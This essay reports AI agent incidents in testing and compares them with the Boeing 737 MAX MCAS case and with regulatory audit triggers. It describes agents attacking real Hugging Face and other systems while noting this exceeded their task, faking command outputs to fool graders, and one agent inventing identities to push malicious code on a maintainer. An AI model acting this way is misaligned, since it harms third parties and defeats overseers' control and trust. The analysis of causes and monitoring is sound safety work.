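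The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that outside systems were beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One declined to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

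Arbital's "more options, more problems" explains part of this behaviour, because every new connection gave the agents more possible ways to pass. It doesn't explain why some agents risked their own chance of passing to help the others, for instance by agreeing to break their own target program so that other agents could see what happened. An optimiser that maximised only its own score would not do this unless it had nothing to lose. Many of these agents considered their own chances close to zero, but at least one still had a large budget left and agreed only after others had pressed it.

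OpenAI's explanation is that its models learned in training to collaborate through an official tool for messaging other agents, and that this habit carried over to agents working on separate tasks. If so, the behaviour resembles the CoinRun agent's run to the right-hand wall. Helping other agents had coincided with doing well on the task in training, and some agents continued to help on the message board, where it no longer did.

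The agents also tried to falsify their own records. In about 7 per cent of METR's transcripts, agents had successfully faked command outputs, apparently always as small tests. The reasoning METR saw was almost always about misleading the automated scoring program, and hardly ever about misleading people. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

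### Agents that had permission to use the internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to find a way into a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. The agents did not have to escape to reach the internet, because the institute had given them access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

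In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unapproved actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unapproved actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

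The number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public offers to collaborate and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. The difference between the models is therefore suggestive, but 122 runs of one test cannot establish how either model behaves elsewhere.

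In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of harm in any of the runs, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

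The agents may not always have known that their targets were real. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), the model mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in names and other data. AISI describes its evidence as mixed and cannot yet be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

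The agents' instructions were also incomplete. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, the prompt listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems they had to leave alone, but it gave no rules for using the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

### A prompt that was wrong about the network

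After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. Its post, quoted in Willison (2026), reports three incidents in six runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

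All the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on another computer. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running its tests. When Claude's search led to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise and broke into them. Anthropic points out that the models had their usual safety training, but not the filters and monitoring that it applies to released models.

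Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not comparable with AISI's rate of about one in 12. Every agent in AISI's test had an open connection, whereas Anthropic's total includes all runs in which a model could have had one. The tasks and the mix of models also differed. A useful comparison would count only runs with a working connection and a similar task.

Defense One (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude acted on the "false belief" that everything it could reach was intended to be in scope. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, agents wrote that they knew they were outside their task and continued. If Anthropic is right, its models made a reasonable inference from a false statement. The transcripts are the best way to test this explanation. If they show that a model noted signs that a system belonged to a real company and still continued, the prompt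 alone cannot explain what it did.

### Faulty tests or faulty training

If the test environments caused these incidents, better sandboxes and accurate prompts should largely prevent them. If training caused them, the same models may exploit any gap they find, including outside tests. Every run combines a model with an environment, so researchers can't separate the two causes from a single incident. They would have to change either the model or the environment and keep the other fixed.

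One way to do this is to give the same model the same sandbox and replace the impossible tasks with solvable ones. OpenAI has some relevant evidence. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in its internal tests, and the test's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

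(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This makes impossible tasks a very plausible cause, though OpenAI did not assign the tasks as an experiment on cheating. Agents also spend longer on tasks they cannot solve, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. A controlled test would give agents equal time on solvable and impossible tasks.

In some of AISI's runs, agents took unapproved actions even though the prompt contained everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI therefore concludes that its faulty prompts "do not fully explain" what happened.

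AISI tested different models in the same environment and found unapproved actions in a much larger share of runs with Mythos 5 than with any other model. This is evidence that the model matters, because the environment alone should have produced more similar rates. The difference may reflect ability as well as training, since a weaker model may not manage to do anything serious. The research model's 95 per cent share of the agents in the Hugging Face attack is harder to interpret. Converting that share to a rate would require knowing how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, and the company withheld some figures about the launches.

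After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside an ExploitGym task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT instead of the bare research prompt. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and because they compare whole packages of instructions and software, they cannot show which part helped.

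The result supports the view that the test set-up was at fault, but it also means that the models' training had not made them stay within bounds by default. The ExploitGym instructions also told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and tried to get around it.

The most direct evidence about training comes from OpenAI's search of the training records for earlier cases, which found that models had received rewards for similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no function for setting the time. The agent took control of more of the computer than anyone had intended, changed the time and received a reward.

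OpenAI reports that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about equally common, but serious cases rose sharply.

These findings weaken OpenAI's description of the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The combination that led to Hugging Face may have been rare, but parts of it had already appeared in unrelated tasks, such as the spreadsheet in May. The findings also make it harder to separate a faulty environment from faulty training. The website without a time setting was a faulty environment, and because it was used in training, it shaped what the model learned. Unlike a fault in a test, which affects one set of runs, a fault in training can affect the model's behaviour in every later environment.

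No outsider has checked this part of the evidence. OpenAI analysed its own records after the event, and METR had agreed to leave training out of its investigation. According to The Decoder, METR would want a fuller investigation to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

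Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would be especially useful, because researchers could give each copy the same test in the same sandbox and see when the behaviour began. They could also train one version with the broken tasks repaired and compare it with the original. Outside researchers can't do either at present, because OpenAI has locked away the research model. METR could not run it even during its visit.

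The evidence so far suggests that the agents' training and their test environment both contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass, and weaknesses in the server made one available. Earlier rewards had probably made the agents more likely to exploit those weaknesses. The evidence also points to both causes in AISI's runs, but how much training contributed is unknown because the institute does not have the developers' training records. A misconfigured environment is the best explanation for Anthropic's incidents, though it rests mainly on the company's own reading of the transcripts.

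### What the organisations had assumed

The three organisations made different mistakes. Anthropic wrongly thought the tests had no internet connection and told the models so. AISI knew exactly what access it had granted but did not expect agents to use it against real people. OpenAI made both kinds of mistake. It did not know that the package server led to the internet, and even after the June alert its staff did not expect agents to do serious damage with what they had found.

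| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Restricted network access would keep agents in their sandboxes, and the June alert did not require staff to stop the test | Any single server or safeguard may fail, so several independent ones have to protect each system |
| AISI | Open internet access was an acceptable risk, and models with safety training might not need explicit limits on its use | Staff must justify internet access each time, and containment must not depend on the agent's restraint |

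AISI made its judgement about internet access for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved. A more capable model could do more with the same connection. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the agents' absolute capabilities had grown while their affordances stayed the same. In the imaginary office, the manager instead added connections to an unchanged controller.

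OpenAI now also uses programs to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and plans to extend this monitoring to all work in which a model has tools. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

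That estimate is plausible, but it comes from applying the system to an incident whose details OpenAI already knew. It also depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. In July they did so openly, and METR found that they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning even while faking the outputs of their commands. METR is not sure why, but suggests that the models may never have learned to hide anything there because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning during training.

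## Reassessing a system whose powers have grown: the 737 MAX and later rules

Aviation has formal procedures for revisiting safety judgements like the one the AI Security Institute made about internet access. A manufacturer that changes an aircraft must show a regulator that the new version is safe. Boeing's 737 MAX went through these procedures, yet two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing everyone on board.

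Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that Boeing had made more powerful a year before the aircraft was certified. MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not search among possible actions or learn from data, so its history shows what can happen when a system that does neither gains more authority.

### A rule for rare manoeuvres

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320, Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its existing 737. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the 737 sat too low for the larger engines to go in the same position as the old ones. Engineers therefore mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of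 attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

The problem appeared in a steep, high-speed turn that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires as a test. As pilots pulled back on the control column, its resistance slackened, although the rules require it to change smoothly. Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve this, so Boeing turned to software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

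The first version of MCAS could act only at higher speeds and when both the angle of attack and the G-force were above certain thresholds. Airline flights do not normally meet these conditions. MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time it acted.

### The redesign of March 2016

Test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers approved a new version of MCAS that could act at those speeds too. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before.

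The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, alternating between left and right. A false high reading from that sensor was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could activate repeatedly, because the 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation and not to the total.

These sensors sit on the outside of the aircraft near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment, a figure cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

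Boeing had earlier built a more cautious MCAS for a US Air Force refuelling tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column, whereas on the 737 MAX they had to recognise the fault and carry out a separate emergency procedure.

### People and documents that missed the change

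Several people and documents still lacked important facts about the more powerful version after Boeing had approved it:

| Person or document | What was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment | The extension to low speeds |
| The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The redesign |
| Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the design | The reliance on one sensor, and the repeated activation |
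| Airline pilots | Any description of MCAS in the manual |

Managers met at 8 a.m. to approve the redesign of MCAS. At 11:16 the same day, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether he knew about the redesign when he made the request.

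The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, but an international panel of aviation authorities had already reached similar conclusions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS changed, and that no one identified how the changes might affect the pilots' workload.

Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA about the extension to low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. According to the panel, the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but the information arrived in fragments and went to groups that did not work together. Both accounts can therefore be accurate, since some people could have known about the new version while others relied on documents describing the old one.

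The way Boeing labelled the software also mattered. In 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabiliser automatically. This description was technically correct. Certification produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

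The angle-of-attack sensors went unreviewed for a different reason. When a manufacturer adapts an existing aircraft, certification concentrates on each change and the areas it affects. Boeing had not changed the sensors and MCAS did not affect them, so they belonged to neither category, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommends that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change".

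### Warnings that did not depend on the documents

Some of the danger was present from the start, so outdated documents are only part of the explanation. In 2012, Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", the FAA's category for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

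In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

In June 2016, a test pilot flying with the more powerful version of MCAS found that it was working against his attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting a week later, participants discussed a false high reading and decided to leave the design as it was. According to the minutes, other systems would also react to the fault, and "MCAS is small in comparison."

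Boeing reconsidered the danger after the redesign but reached the wrong conclusion. The word "small" fits a movement of 0.6 degrees better than one of 2.5 degrees, though neither figure appears in the minutes.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they had trained for, and respond within four seconds. But a faulty sensor also sets off several other warnings that seem unrelated. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them together.

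### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had given a false high reading, and MCAS had activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to keep the nose up. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. That crash also followed a false sensor reading.

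MCAS had also activated on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but the plane landed safely, so a false reading did not make a crash inevitable. The Safety Board compared all three flights and found that the crews had responded differently on each, and none had responded as Boeing assumed.

### Greater authority without an optimiser

The MCAS case shows that a controller can become much more dangerous even when its sensor stays the same. The risk from a false reading depends on how often one occurs while the controller can act on it, and on how much damage the action can do. The redesign increased both by letting MCAS act during more of the flight and move the stabiliser further, so an assessment of the sensor alone would have missed the added risk.

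However, the case provides little evidence about how optimisers behave, because MCAS followed a rule its engineers had written, which was to push the nose down when its sensor showed a high angle. Anyone with an up-to-date description of MCAS could have worked out what a false reading would do. BCOOLER's engineers, by contrast, could not predict which settings its search would choose. Reviewers of a system like that need to find out what it does with its sensors and actions, as well as having an accurate list of them.

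The case also cannot show how often giving software more authority leads to an accident. Investigators studied MCAS because two aircraft had crashed, and there is no comparable record of software that gained authority without harm.

### Laws that require a new review

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules for deciding whether the 737 MAX needed a completely new certificate. The FAA's guidance reserved new certificates for "substantial" changes, concentrated on large structural ones, and did not count changes to software or to the crew's role. The guidance therefore did not lead anyone to examine MCAS as part of a substantially new aircraft.

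Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Makers of large passenger aircraft must now give the FAA details of any system that operates safety-critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including its intended functions and the ways it can fail. They must also disclose any later design change or discovery that would materially alter this information. The act also directs the FAA to have changes evaluated in the context of the whole aircraft.

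This law would almost certainly have required Boeing to disclose the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A new sensor for such a system would probably have to be disclosed too, because it can introduce new ways for the system to fail. But the FAA's engineers would still have to recognise the danger from the information disclosed.

The European Union's AI Act requires a high-risk system to go through its conformity assessment again after a "substantial modification". This means a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Changes that a learning system makes to itself do not count if the provider specified them in advance and documented them.

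A new data feed is therefore not automatically a substantial modification. Suppose an employer gives a program that ranks job applicants access to their social media posts. If the provider had not planned for this, the feed would probably count as a substantial modification, because it could make the rankings less accurate or more discriminatory. The office ventilation controller would probably not be high-risk, so its manager could connect it to the booking system without review under these rules.

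The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of machine-learning medical devices get some changes approved in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Other changes generally need one if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

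A plan can include a new input. For example, the maker of a program that analyses scans could plan to accept images from another make of scanner once the program passes a test. If the plan does not mention the new scanner, the maker has to decide whether the change is significant enough to require a new application.

| Rules | Trigger for review | Whether a new sensor or connection counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
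| US aircraft law | A change that materially alters the safety information already disclosed | Probably, if it feeds a system that operates safety-critical controls |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or purpose | Only if it has one of those effects |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | Not if the plan covers it; otherwise only if it is significant |

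Under all three sets of rules, the company is normally the first to judge whether a change is important enough. This is practical because regulators could not examine every software update. But the minutes of Boeing's June 2016 meeting describe its latest adjustments to MCAS as minimal and record the conclusion that they needed no additional flight testing. A company that underestimates a change may also fail to report it.

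### Auditing changes in affordances

Sharkey and colleagues want an audit, including a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests, before any change to an AI system's affordances. The requirement would depend less on whether the developer considers a change minor. It would cover new tools and connections, as well as releasing a system to more people, removing a safety filter or letting the system continue to learn during use. Under a similar rule for aircraft, the larger stabiliser movement would have required an audit even if Boeing considered it minor.

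The proposal comes from a causal chain that Sharkey and colleagues trace backwards from an AI system's effects. Read forwards, its main steps are:

1. Computing power and training data feed the learning process.
2. Learning produces the system's internal structure.
3. That structure determines the system's absolute capabilities (everything it could do with any affordances) and its propensities, meaning its tendency to do one thing rather than another.
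4. The available affordances determine which of those capabilities the system can use at present.
5. The resulting behaviour affects the world.

Decisions about security, deployment, training design and company governance influence these steps. An auditor who watches only for bad effects finds problems at the last step, after the damage is done. Affordances are useful to intervene on because a developer can often change them quickly, by revoking a password or cutting off internet access, without retraining the system.

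Sharkey and colleagues want audits to become more thorough as either a system's absolute capabilities or its affordances grow, because the two can increase separately. They also warn that a highly capable system may be unsafe even with few affordances. For example, a system whose only connection is a terminal for talking to researchers might still persuade them to give it internet access.

In practice, absolute capabilities and affordances are harder to separate, because a new tool often comes with a prompt with instructions for using it. Sharkey and colleagues define the system to include its prompt, so adding instructions for hacking software can increase the system's absolute capabilities as well as its affordances. An auditor would therefore have to test the model together with the tool and its instructions, even if the model had already been tested alone.

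### Cost, hidden connections and rare behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues deliberately put safety ahead of cost, political viability and current technical limits, though they believe developers could carry out all their proposals. The proposals could require a lot of testing, because tools can interact. A system with ten tools that can each be switched on or off has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and an eleventh tool doubles that number. If testing each combination took one day, the eleventh tool would add 1,024 days of tests, so auditors would have to decide which combinations matter enough to test.

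Staged deployment would reduce the harm from a mistake. The developer would first give the new access to a small group of trusted testers and extend it only if they found no serious problem. This works best for faults that appear quickly and do limited damage.

A second difficulty is that some connections appear without anyone proposing a change, so they do not trigger an audit. In the office, the supplier of the booking system might add control of the door locks in an ordinary update. The ventilation controller could then affect the doors, although the manager had changed nothing. Sharkey and colleagues assign unintended access to separate security audits, which should look for interfaces a system can reach without permission. These audits would have to be repeated as other people's systems change, and they would need to find connections that nobody has listed.

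Tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a system does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, 300 tests would miss it about 74 per cent of the time. In a million runs after release, it would occur about 1,000 times.

Auditors would need about 70,000 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour as rare as the break-ins in Anthropic's past tests, which occurred in about one run in 23,500. Even that figure assumes the behaviour is as common in the tests as in real use.

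Sharkey and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. They hope researchers will eventually be able to inspect a model's internal structure and predict what it would do in new situations, but in 2023 they judged the available methods inadequate for making such predictions confidently. Until better methods exist, an audit can reduce uncertainty about a new connection but cannot certify that the connection is safe.

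### What AI developers have promised

Some developers have accepted a similar trigger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories to its safety chapter must update their risk assessment if a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially. One example in the code is access to additional tools. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must complete the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. This is close to the proposal of Sharkey and colleagues, but the developer still decides whether a change is material.

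Companies' own policies have used different triggers for reassessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a new review when a significant change in deployment, which can include new features, makes a model's earlier safety reports no longer applicable. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. It also required one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Connecting a new tool could contribute to those improvements but did not trigger an assessment by itself.

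OpenAI carried out a new assessment before it released ChatGPT agent, a product that could use a web browser and run commands on a computer, in July 2025. As a precaution, the company treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards. OpenAI had also trained a new model for the product, so this example does not show whether the company would have done the same for an old model with new tools.

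The code's deadline and the ChatGPT agent assessment both concern releases to customers. But in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained their extra access during an internal test, through a connection the company did not know about. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outside organisations to assess training runs as a standard part of AI safety. Outsiders could then examine a model's access before release, but they too would have to look for connections the developer had not listed.
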